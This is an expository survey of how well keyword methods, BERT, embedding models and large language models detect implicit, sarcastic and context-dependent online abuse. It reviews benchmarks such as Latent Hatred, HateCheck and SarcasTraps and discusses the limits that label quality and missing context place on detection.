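A classifier that treats "football" as a sign of sexism has learned a keyword, even though nobody put the word on a list. Supporters of neural networks and pretrained models expect them to go beyond keywords and respond to what a sentence means. Implicit abuse is a good test of this because it contains so few words that a keyword method could match. It also causes many errors. Half of the toxic Wikipedia comments that van Aken and colleagues' ensemble missed contained no swearword or common hate word.

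### What a polite insult requires

The invented post "The new neighbours are immigrants, so count the spoons after dinner" contains no abusive words. To see the insult, a reader has to know that people count the spoons when they suspect a guest of stealing, and notice that "so" makes being an immigrant the reason for the suspicion. If the post said "magicians" instead of "immigrants", it would be a harmless joke.

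A lexicon of abuse contains none of these words. Adding "immigrants" would catch the post, along with every friendly post about immigrants.

"Count the spoons" is probably too rare in the training posts for an n-gram classifier to learn a useful weight for it. "Immigrants" may have a high weight, because several teams searched for abuse of immigrants when they collected their data. The classifier might then flag the post, but it would probably also flag "The new neighbours are immigrants, so invite them to dinner."

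A recurrent network can keep "immigrants" in its state until it reaches "spoons", so it can treat the combination differently from either word alone. But it would have to learn from labelled posts that counting spoons implies theft, because the embedding of "spoons" mostly captures the word's similarity to words like "forks".

A pretrained model's general training text probably included the expression, but the model must still learn during fine-tuning to classify accusations of this kind as abuse. If nearly all the abusive posts in the fine-tuning data contain slurs, the model can reduce its training loss by detecting slurs, without using much else that it learned in pretraining.

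### Tweets from hate groups

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) assembled a large collection of abuse that mostly lacks abusive words. They started with the eight largest ideological clusters of American hate groups, as listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. For each cluster they took the three most-followed Twitter accounts, yielding 4.7 million tweets in total from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then removed those that Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled offensive and those containing a word from either of two lists of swearwords and slurs. As a result, only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain an expletive, compared with about 70% in Davidson and colleagues' dataset.

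Three crowd-workers labelled each tweet. By majority vote, 933 tweets were explicit hate, 4,909 were implicit hate and 13,291 were not hateful. Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit tweets into six categories. Some categories were very small (only 57 tweets were threats), so the researchers enlarged them. They used BERT to pick out likely examples from 364,300 unlabelled tweets, took more from two other datasets, and had the assistants label all of these additions.

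Researchers tested how well linear support vector machines and BERT could distinguish implicitly hateful tweets from harmless ones. They trained one version of BERT with extra tweets paraphrased by machine translation.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flag every tweet* | 36 | 100 | 53 |
| Perspective, Jigsaw's commercial detector | 50.1 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| Support vector machine, GloVe embeddings | 56.5 | 65.3 | 60.6 |
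| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 59.5 | 68.8 | 63.9 |
| Support vector machine, single words | 61.4 | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| BERT | 72.1 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| BERT, extra training tweets | 67.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 |
| The same, with Wikidata | 67.6 | 72.3 | 69.9 |
| The same, with ConceptNet | 68.6 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

*Percentages for the hateful class. The first row is an estimate from the accuracies that the researchers report.*

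Perspective barely beats a program that flags everything. The best support vector machine scores 11 points higher than that program, and the best version of BERT scores 6 points higher still.

BERT's higher precision is weaker evidence of "compositional understanding beyond simple keyword-matching" than ElSherief and colleagues suggested. Without the extra tweets, BERT found slightly fewer hateful tweets than a support vector machine that used single words. Its only advantage was fewer false alarms, which a better choice of keywords could also achieve. BERT found more hateful tweets with the extra tweets, but the support vector machines had neither those tweets nor character n-grams.

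The share of hateful tweets that the best version of BERT missed varies greatly by category.

| Category | What it covers | Tweets | Added to enlarge the category | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | Praise for hate groups, their ideas or the strength of one's own group | 1,269 | 7% | 36.3% |
| White grievance | Claims that the majority are the real victims of racism | 1,538 | 5% | 29.6% |
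| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links between a group and crime, terrorism or other bad traits | 1,133 | 9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Suggestions that one group is worth less than another | 863 | 72% | 12.3% |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour and satire that demean a group | 797 | 83% | 9.3% |
| Threats | Indirect threats, including threats to people's rights | 666 | 91% | 5.5% |

Incitement may be hard to detect because a slogan about pride in one's own group need not mention a victim. The low figures at the bottom of the table don't show that BERT is good at irony, because most of the tweets in the last three categories were picked out by BERT itself or came from other datasets. The researchers warned that the tweets BERT picked out may be easier than usual, and that those from other datasets may contain accidental clues to the label. The miss rates of 23% to 36% are therefore a better guide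 to how BERT would do on tweets not selected in this way.

The researchers also read 100 of the hateful tweets that BERT had missed. About 15% used coded symbols, such as abbreviations of white supremacist slogans. In 19%, the insult came from joining two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white", where "and" hints at a reason. Another 25% depended on how the writer presented a person or group, for example by giving the religion of three convicted men in a headline. BERT also tended to raise false alarms simply because tweets contained words such as "Jew" or "Black".

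### Supplying the missing knowledge

Looking up what names and slogans refer to didn't improve classification when ElSherief and colleagues tried it. They matched words in the tweets to entries in Wikidata, a database of facts, and ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations. They then averaged the embeddings of the matching entries and gave the result to the classifier along with BERT's output. This lowered F1 slightly, and by about 4 points when the task was to sort tweets into the six categories. The result isn't very surprising, because an embedding for "Islam" contains no information about why a headline mentions a convict's religion.

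In *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Lin (2022) gave the classifier written descriptions of things named in the tweets. The writer of one tweet promises that Charlottesville was only the beginning, which readers can recognize as a threat only if they know about the white supremacist rally there in 2017. Lin used a program called an entity linker to find names in each tweet, then added the first two sentences of the matching Wikipedia articles. F1 rose from 65% to 75% for distinguishing hateful tweets from harmless ones, but fell from 52% to 41% for sorting tweets into the six categories.

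Brook and Markov (2025) repeated the method in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* but did not reproduce the gain, and macro F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The entity linker depends on capital letters, which many tweets lack, and it found a name in only 45% of the tweets. It also made wrong links, such as supplying the definition of a trump card for a tweet about Donald Trump and foreign workers. In a sample of 100 tweets, 18 of its 79 links were wrong, and it missed 28 names.

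Brook and Markov then used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large language model from Google, to write a paragraph of background for each tweet, including any implied meaning. The prompt did not include the purpose, which was to detect hate. A small neural network received separate embeddings of the tweet and the paragraph.

This raised macro F1 to 0.75, only a point more than ConceptNet achieved in the same experiment. The added background helped with some tweets, but it also made the classifier miss 158 hateful tweets it had previously caught, often because a long, neutral explanation followed a short and obvious attack. It also produced 187 new false alarms. One was a tweet warning that joining the "groypers", a far-right movement, ruins people's lives. The added paragraph described the movement's racism, and the classifier apparently attributed that racism to the tweet's writer.

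### False alarms on harmless sentences

A program can catch a lot of implicit abuse just by flagging posts that name a group people often attack, whatever the posts say about it. To expose this, a test needs harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, wrote 3,728 short test sentences, guided by earlier research and by interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. The sentences make up 29 tests, of which 18 use hateful sentences and 11 use harmless ones. Most of the sentences come from templates filled in with each of seven groups. For example, "I hate immigrants" has a harmless counterpart in "I love immigrants".

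They tested two commercial detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on Founta and colleagues'.

| Type of sentence | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | | | | |
| Implicit insults to a group | 71 | 61 | 85 | 0 |
| **Harmless** | | | | |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 79 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
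| Praise for a group | 78 | 47 | 46 | 0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87 | 88 | 96 | 4 |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 73 | 67 | 84 | 20 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 60 | 67 | 72 | 81 |
| **Balanced accuracy, all 29 tests** | 56 | 57 | 69 | 48 |

*Share of sentences flagged, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless ones passed; guessing gives 50.*

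BERT trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 71% of implicit insults but also 79% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two immigrants", so its decisions probably depended mostly on the name of the group. After training on Founta's tweets instead, BERT flagged implicit insults more often than neutral sentences, by 20 percentage points. For Perspective the difference was 69 points, which is good evidence that it used more than the name, but it still flagged nearly every sentence saying that a group does *not* deserve to die.

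The same detectors each passed at least 98% of harmless sentences with profanity, presumably because the training data for the BERT models contained plenty of harmless swearing. That data probably contains far fewer examples of negated hate and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate). Röttger and colleagues suggested adding such posts, since the two BERT models have the same design and differ only in the tweets used to train them. By mistaking these posts for hate, the detectors could lead a site to delete posts by people who are defending themselves.

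HateCheck is a limited test of implicit abuse. Only one of its 29 tests covers such abuse directly, and the insults in that test are not very subtle; one says that a group belongs in a zoo. The researchers also left out humour because the people they interviewed disagreed about when a joke is hateful.

### Embeddings that carry over to other datasets

A classifier that has learned the slogans of American extremists should do badly on implicit abuse from elsewhere. One that has learned something about how people insinuate should do better. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the implicit and harmless tweets from Latent Hatred and tested them on three other datasets:

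- SBIC, a collection of social media posts that express social biases;
- DynaHate, whose writers tried to fool a classifier;
- ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements, toxic and benign, about 13 minority groups.

ToxiGen is the most relevant dataset here because its toxic and harmless statements are about the same groups. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), ToxiGen's creators found that standard toxicity classifiers did worse on its implicit hate than on explicit hate.

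The new models were general-purpose embedding models, larger than BERT and trained on more text to place similar passages close together and different ones further apart. The largest, NV-Embed, has 7 billion weights.

| Model, trained on Latent Hatred | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result on each dataset | 80.6 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, a text-generating model | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
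| Jasper, 2 billion weights | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed, original weights unchanged | 79.8 | 72.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |

*Macro F1, in percent.*

The best new model gained only 1.1 points on held-out tweets from Latent Hatred, but NV-Embed gained 9, 9.5 and more than 20 points on the three outside datasets. These larger gains are the strongest evidence so far that a learned representation can contain something about implied meaning, because the tweets and ToxiGen's statements come from entirely different sources and can share few slogans or hashtags. Even with its original weights unchanged and only a small classifier trained on top, NV-Embed beat all the earlier results on the outside datasets. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-8B is slightly larger and did much worse.

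Some of the gain on ToxiGen could arise because a language model wrote its statements, which may be unusually predictable for another language model. NV-Embed's scores also depend on wording in odd ways. It gave a hate probability of 0.71 to a statement that Muslims are superior and 0.68 to one calling them stupid. It may have learned this from tweets in which "superior" usually referred to white supremacy. It also missed a tweet about the "alt-right" that makes sense only to readers who know the movement.

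### Sorting posts by what they require

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sorts posts by the information a classifier needs, so that a large language model doesn't have to run on every comment. Shallow posts have an obvious intent. Targeted posts allude to a person, place or event that the classifier must identify. Context-dependent posts make sense only with background that is missing from the text.

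Their system, FAID, gives BERT definitions of the three categories and a post, and has it fill in a blank with the category. Each category then has its own procedure:

- For shallow posts, BERT fills in another blank to say whether the post is hateful.
- For targeted posts, GPT-4 writes an explanation, and a separately trained BERT model judges the post and explanation together.
- For context-dependent posts, GPT-4 infers the background by following a written "playbook". During training, several copies of the model criticise and revise the playbook after each example.

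On Latent Hatred, FAID reached an accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4 alone. Both had only a handful of labelled examples, so these figures are not comparable with those of models trained on thousands of tweets. FAID's procedure for targeted posts also trains on the unlabelled test posts, using its predictions as labels, which gave it an advantage that a live site couldn't easily copy.

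Accuracy was lowest on the shallow posts, which were supposed to be easy. It was 63.7% on those, compared with 81.2% on targeted posts and 68.1% on context-dependent ones. Using the playbook on the shallow posts raised accuracy to 71.0%, so the simpler procedure saved time but lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Better sorting would hardly help, since overall accuracy rose by only half a point when people chose the categories instead of BERT.

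Even so, FAID was faster and slightly more accurate on SBIC than a system in which language models debate the difficult posts. It took 1.8 seconds per post, compared with 6.4 for the debate system. If most comments on a site are shallow, FAID's average time would be even lower, because BERT processes each shallow comment in a few hundredths of a second.

### Current language models

On short, clear sentences, the large language models of 2026 pass most of the tests that BERT failed. For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September on four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Without any training on labelled posts, the models reached a balanced accuracy of 95% to 97%, compared with 69% for Perspective in 2020 and about 57% for the two BERT models.

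HateCheck's labels are public, but the models' remaining errors suggest that they are unlikely to have simply memorised them. Wang and Song compared sentences that differed only in the group they named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Memorisation would not explain why a model classifies the same sentence correctly for six groups but incorrectly for the seventh.

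Judging by their explanations, the models treated "I really can't stand [group] like you" as an attack on a group when the target was trans people, but as dislike of one person when the target was women. Adding HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt didn't close the gap. MiniMax M3.1 Flash showed almost no gap, so it isn't inevitable in large models.

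Sentences written for a test are easier to classify than real comments, where the usual error is over-flagging. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave language models comments that people had labelled harmless. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was roughly five times as likely to wrongly flag a comment if it contained an offensive term. About half of its false alarms were on comments without one, but those comments were more than five times as common in the data. All eleven models in a wider comparison flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive terms, though larger models generally made fewer mistakes.

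The researchers also found that adding a few words about a topic to the start of a comment could change how often a model flagged it. Keywords therefore still affect large language models, even if the keywords are now about politics or conspiracy theories rather than slurs.

GPT-5-mini also mistakes harmless text for hateful text more often than the reverse. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared its classifications with human labels on 7,838 machine-written texts. The model agreed with 86.4% of the labels, but classified 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score of 0.865 was almost identical to the 0.864 of TweetHate, an older specialised detector.

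Asking a model to reason before it answers may help with posts that rely on metaphor, irony or outside knowledge. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), Becker and colleagues report that this significantly improves results on such posts. But they also cite a benchmark of hostile arguments that stay within a site's rules, and many systems that detect explicit hate fail on it.

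### When the label is the doubtful part

Progress looks much slower on real tweets than on HateCheck. F1 on the hateful tweets in Latent Hatred rose from 70% for BERT in 2021 to 74% for NV-Embed in 2025, though the two teams used somewhat different selections of tweets. Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted without training, scored only 65%. A current model may do better, but better models may not be able to raise the score much further.

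All three crowd-workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. Suppose, to keep things simple, that there are two possible labels and that each worker independently picks the right one with probability q. The chance that all three agree is

q³ + (1 − q)³

which equals 0.456 when q is about 0.76. The chance that the majority is right is then

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.86

On these assumptions, a perfect detector would match only about 86% of the labels. Jasper, the best model in Cheremetiev and colleagues' comparison, already matches 85%.

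The calculation is rough. Workers had three labels, and some of their disagreements must have been about whether a hateful tweet was explicit or implicit, which would raise the ceiling. A classifier can also score above the ceiling by learning mistakes that the workers tended to share. But independent evidence shows errors on this scale. When the trained assistants reviewed the 4,909 tweets that crowd-workers had labelled implicit hate, they rejected 756 (15%) as not hateful. They did not review the 13,291 "not hateful" tweets, so nobody knows how many of those are hateful.

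Later researchers have questioned some "hateful" labels and some "harmless" ones. Brook and Markov mention a tweet labelled hateful that seems only to report that more Israelis are moving to Berlin. Cheremetiev and colleagues found tweets labelled harmless that they considered obviously hateful. HateCheck largely avoids the problem (its Fleiss's kappa is 0.93), but it does so by leaving out cases that people disagree about.

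One experiment suggests that correcting labels can make a classifier fairer while lowering its score. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), researchers assumed that a tweet in African American English and its equivalent in white-aligned English should have the same label, and changed the training labels that broke this rule. This reduced false alarms on African American English more than any other method they tried, but F1 fell by a point. They warned that the test labels contained the same bias, so a classifier could score well by reproducing it.

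Some of the "false alarms" from large language models may likewise be correct. Wang, Yu and colleagues list the comment "Can you read?", which people had labelled harmless but a GPT model classified as belittling. It is probably belittling as a reply to someone who has just misunderstood an article, but it could be a sincere question to someone holding a blurry photograph of a sign.

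## Sarcasm and missing context

A comment such as "Can you read?" is hard to label without the conversation it came from, and sarcasm is often hard to label for the same reason. Some sarcastic posts are insults phrased as praise or a joke, and these should count as abuse. A site should not delete posts that imitate an insult, however, when the writer is making fun of people who say such things seriously.

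The invented sentence "Lock up the spoons, the immigrants are coming to dinner" would accuse the guests of theft if a host who distrusts immigrants posted it as a warning. If an immigrant posted it in reply to someone who had just called all immigrants thieves, it would ridicule that accusation.

### The limit on text alone

A classifier that receives only the text has to give every copy of this sentence the same score. If p(x) is the share of posts with the text x that are hateful, the classifier can be right about at most the larger of p(x) and 1 − p(x). Its accuracy over all posts therefore can't exceed

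E[max(p(x), 1 − p(x))]

where E is the average over posts. Suppose people post the spoons sentence 100 times, 70 times as an insult and 30 times as a parody. The most accurate policy is to flag every copy, including the 30 parodies. A larger network might estimate the 70% better, but it still couldn't tell which 70 posts were the insults. Few sentences recur word for word, but the same reasoning applies to a sentence that occurs once, with p(x) as the probability that its writer meant it, given only the words.

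Real posts can be misleading without their context. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) quotes a tweet that calls a group of victims "the worst". It looks cruel on its own, but it is a sarcastic reply to a tweet about a university trustee's limited sympathy for the victims in an abuse case.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that context is part of what makes a post toxic, not just extra evidence about it. Ignoring context also harms people who oppose abuse. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) warns that systems misclassify posts that repeat hateful words only to object to them. But a site can't exempt everything that looks like counterspeech, because people also use its form to harass their opponents.

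### SarcasTraps

The limit matters only for posts that are ambiguous without their context, but detectors also fail on sarcasm that readers can work out for themselves. For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short entries under a shared title. They searched for titles about Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and immigrants or refugees, and picked those where hostility seemed likely.

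Three native speakers labelled each entry separately for hate speech and sarcasm. If an entry was sarcastic, they worked out what the writer meant and then decided whether that was hateful. Under a title asking whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world, one user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do, which is sarcastic and harmless. In the collection, 94 entries are both hateful and sarcastic, 154 are only hateful, 107 are only sarcastic and 124 are neither.

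Metin and Keküllüoğlu fine-tuned BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, and XLM-RoBERTa, a related multilingual model, on two existing Turkish datasets. They trained each model five times on each dataset, giving it both the title and the entry. They also prompted GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, two large language models, with a definition of hate speech and no examples.

| Model | Plain hate | Sarcastic hate | Plain harmless | Sarcastic harmless |
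|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, trained on SU-HS | 79 | 37 | 15 | 14 |
| BERTurk, trained on Mayda | 82 | 40 | 20 | 23 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on SU-HS | 68 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on Mayda | 66 | 32 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 99 | 82 | 26 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3, prompted | 98 | 76 | 42 | 60 |

*Share of entries flagged as hateful, in percent. The first two columns are recall; the last two follow from the reported accuracy and recall.*

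Sarcasm roughly halved the recall of every fine-tuned model. All four missed 41 of the 94 sarcastic attacks, and the attacks they missed often involved mock praise or an implied threat. The large language models caught most of the sarcastic hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, often mistaking political criticism for hate.

GPT-4.1 flagged far more sarcastic hate than BERTurk, mostly because it flagged more entries of every kind. It flagged sarcastic hate 27 percentage points more often than harmless sarcasm, compared with 23 points for BERTurk trained on SU-HS. On plain entries, the differences between hateful and harmless entries were 73 and 64 points, respectively. GPT-4.1's F1 on the sarcastic entries was 0.670, barely above the 0.637 from flagging them all, and Llama's was 0.620.

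These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best current ones can do. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of sarcasm. Sarcastic hate probably contains fewer openly hostile words than plain hate, and the fine-tuned models might have missed it for that reason alone.

### Training on sarcasm first

If detectors miss sarcastic hate because they have seen too little sarcasm, extra training on sarcasm should help. In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) trained two networks on 104,161 Reddit comments labelled sarcastic or not, then on the tweets in Latent Hatred, and finally on ETHOS, a set of 998 comments that includes both explicit and implicit hate. One network, BERT+BiLSTM, passes the output of a fixed BERT through two-way LSTM layers. The other, CNN+LSTM, is much smaller, with about 70,000 weights.

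| BERT+BiLSTM, tested on | Sarcasm first? | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHOS | no | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.756 | 0.732 |
| ETHOS | yes | 0.771 | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| Latent Hatred, all hate | no | 0.626 | 0.726 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Latent Hatred, all hate | yes | 0.670 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.750 |
| Latent Hatred, implicit hate only | no | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.596 | 0.694 |
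| Latent Hatred, implicit hate only | yes | 0.592 | 0.661 | 0.596 | 0.699 |

The researchers reported that recall on ETHOS rose by "9.7%", by which they mean 9.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 13%.

Only BERT+BiLSTM showed a benefit. After the same training, CNN+LSTM had an AUC of 0.51 on ETHOS, hardly better than guessing. Cabrera and colleagues give no result for CNN+LSTM trained without sarcasm, so the training may have helped it, but not enough to make it a useful detector.

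Even BERT+BiLSTM's gain on ETHOS may not come from sarcasm. Cabrera and colleagues list 126,639 training examples for the version with sarcasm, which is the total of all three datasets, and 998 for the version without, which is ETHOS alone. If these figures are right, the version without sarcasm also wasn't trained on the 21,480 tweets from Latent Hatred, and training on those tweets could account for much of the improvement.

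The results are mixed for implicit hate, where training on sarcasm should help most. Precision rose and recall fell, so the network mainly became less likely to label text as implicit hate. The article reports the same F1 for both versions, but the precision and recall it gives for the version trained on sarcasm imply an F1 of about 0.62. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the classification threshold, barely changed.

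Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to sort Reddit replies into hate, counter-speech and neutral comments. Training the model on sarcasm first lowered its weighted F1 from 0.58 to 0.51 and the share of counter-speech it found from 36% to 4%. Training it first to recognise whether a reply agrees with the comment above it instead raised F1 to 0.61. That makes sense, since a reply counts as counter-speech only if it opposes something hateful.

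Sarcasm also varies between websites. According to *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), earlier researchers usually worked with one dataset and one style of sarcasm at a time, which can produce fragile detectors. A network trained on jokes from Reddit may not recognise mock politeness on another site.

### Giving the classifier some context

Another remedy is to give the classifier some of the missing context. Gao and Huang (2017), in *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, labelled all 1,528 comments in ten Fox News discussions, 435 of them as hateful. One commenter wrote "no work, no beer" in misspelled Spanish. The headline was about work requirements for food stamps, so the comment implied that Latino immigrants abuse food stamps. Gao and Huang added the headline and the commenter's user name as inputs to a logistic regression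 and to a bidirectional LSTM with attention.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, tested whether seeing a comment's context changes how people judge its toxicity. Two groups of crowd-workers judged the same 250 Wikipedia comments, but only one group saw the preceding comment and the discussion title. The groups' majority labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it. The researchers then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and tried several ways of feeding the preceding comment to a classifier.

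Brook and Markov's method has Gemini write background for each tweet and does not need the surrounding conversation. They also tried it on 10,995 internet memes, half of them misogynous.

| Posts and classifier | Context added | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, logistic regression | headline and user name | F1 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| Fox News, LSTM | headline | F1 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
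| Fox News, LSTM | user name | F1 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Wikipedia, BERT | preceding comment | AUC | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Wikipedia, Perspective | preceding comment | AUC | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| Reddit, RoBERTa | preceding comment | weighted F1 | 58 | 61 |
| Latent Hatred, small neural network | generated background | macro F1 | 72 | 75 |
| Memes, small neural network | generated background | macro F1 | 79 | 85 |

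*All scores are percentages. The Reddit figures are from Yu and colleagues.*

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. They suspected that too few comments depend on context for it to affect an average. The gain in accuracy over a whole test set is

overall gain = share of posts that depend on context × gain on those posts

so if 5% of posts depend on context and reading it corrects a fifth of them, accuracy rises by only 1 point.

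In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues studied 10,000 news comments that people had labelled both with and without the preceding comment. The majority label stayed the same for 94.7% of them. Giving Perspective the preceding comment made no visible difference to its average error, but clearly reduced its error on comments where context had changed the share of "toxic" votes by at least 20 percentage points.

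A problem that affects only 5% of all comments could still affect a large share of the toxic ones. In the sample of 250, workers who saw the context labeled 16 comments toxic, and nine of those had seemed harmless to workers who didn't see it. These numbers are tiny, and the two groups would have disagreed about some comments even with identical information.

The Wikipedia experiment was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Only about 30 comments in each test set were toxic, and the standard errors were mostly between 1.5 and 4 points of AUC, so Perspective's improvement of 2.6 points could be real.

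Yu and colleagues had a better chance of finding an effect of context, because they looked for conversations containing hate words and asked about counter-speech. Showing people the preceding comment changed 38.3% of their labels. Context still improved F1 by only 3 points, but 19% of the errors it corrected involved sarcasm or irony.

Gao and Huang's gains may instead come from how they split their data. They divided individual comments between training and testing, so the same ten headlines appeared in both. A classifier could learn that comments under one headline are often hateful without relating the headline to the comment. Testing on whole discussions it had never seen would have prevented this.

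Menini and colleagues show that context can also make the task harder. They had people relabel 8,018 of Founta and colleagues' tweets, and the share judged abusive fell from 18% to 10% when people could read the earlier tweets. BERT had a macro F1 of 0.89 on the labels for isolated tweets, but no more than 0.77 on the labels made in context, even with the earlier tweets as input. The gap remained when both sets had equal numbers of abusive tweets. Swearing was a much weaker clue to the labels made in context, as its correlation with the "abusive" label dropped from 0.77 to 0.39.

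### Background written by a language model

Generated background can't overcome the limit described above. Gemini generates it from the post alone, so identical posts get the same background, apart from chance differences, and the classifier still has no information about who wrote them or why. Gemini can add general knowledge, such as what a slogan refers to, which would help with a post that alludes to a news event but not with the spoons sentence.

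The method of adding the background mattered as much as having it. Brook and Markov got their best results on tweets by embedding the tweet and its background separately. Appending the background to the tweet scored 73, perhaps because the background was more than four times as long as the tweet and outweighed it. Mixing the two inside the embedding model, or having Gemini rewrite the tweet to include the background, scored 71, one point lower than using no background.

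The larger gain on memes may come less from background knowledge than from Gemini's access to the image. Without the background text, the classifier had only the meme's text and a description of the picture. Gemini processed the meme itself when it generated the background, so its output could include details missing from the description. When the researchers prompted Gemini to classify each meme as misogynous or not, it scored 86, one point above their best combined system.

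Real context may also help large language models. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), adding a short description of the video or post under discussion raised the recall of four models by 12 points on average. The description let them catch a comment they had otherwise missed, which asked why people had elected "a sick person", meaning a politician who had struggled in an interview. SarcasTraps is a reason to check for false alarms as well.

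*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) notes that abusive language detection systems still usually classify a single message without the comment it answers.

### A dataset that could settle the question

None of these tests shows whether a current model understands sarcastic abuse. SarcasTraps never presents the same words with two meanings, and Latent Hatred's irony category consists mostly of tweets selected by BERT or taken from other datasets.

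A better dataset would put each sentence into two threads, one where it is an insult and one where it is a parody. A model would get credit for a pair only if it classified both correctly. A classifier that labels a sentence the same way in both threads would score zero, and random guessing would score 25%. With 500 pairs, a score of 70% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare most models.

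Some pairs should differ only in the preceding comment and others only in the writer's earlier posts, so that a site could see which information it needs. Each sarcastic insult should have a literal version, such as "Immigrants steal". A model that flags the literal version but misses the sarcastic one has a problem with sarcasm, while one that misses both has a more basic problem. The threads would have to be new or unpublished, so that their labels could not have been in any model's training data.

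The labels are the hardest part of the dataset. *iSarcasm* (2019) used labels from the people who wrote the posts, and existing models did poorly on it. But people who post abuse have a reason to say they were joking, so the dataset would also need judgments from readers who had seen the whole thread, including members of the group in question, and a separate score for cases where these readers disagreed with the writer. People should take the same test as the models, because readers misjudge sarcasm too. Even the three annotators of SarcasTraps, who knew the site well, agreed less about sarcasm (a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.66) than about hate (0.76).

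## What happens on new datasets and in new communities

Context also includes the site where people post. "I'm going to crush you" sounds like a threat on a political forum but is ordinary banter between two chess players. A developer who trains a classifier on political tweets and installs it on a chess forum will run into this problem and several others, and most published experiments measure their combined effect.

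### What changes from one community to the next

Vocabulary is the most obvious difference. A classifier that counts words will have no weight for "patzer", a chess players' insult for a weak player, if the word never appeared in the political tweets. A pretrained model has probably seen it in general text, so it can treat "you patzer" much like "you idiot". Better representations should help most with this kind of change. But as Yin and Zubiaga point out, embeddings learned from general text, where "Skype" is the name of a program, will not reflect its use as a code word for an ethnic group.

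Topics and targets also change. Abuse in political tweets is aimed at politicians and immigrants, while abuse on the chess forum may be about women players or suspected cheats. A good representation of how insults are phrased can still be useful in a new community, but a classifier that relied on the names of groups will have learned little that applies there.

The share of abuse affects how many flags are right even if the posts themselves are no harder to classify. If π is the share of posts that are abusive, r is recall and f is the share of clean posts that the classifier flags, then

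precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A classifier that catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest has a precision of 87% on a dataset where 30% of posts are abusive, but 14% on a forum where 1% are. Moving the threshold can trade some recall for precision, and a representation that separates the classes better lowers the false positive rate, but precision still depends on how common abuse is.

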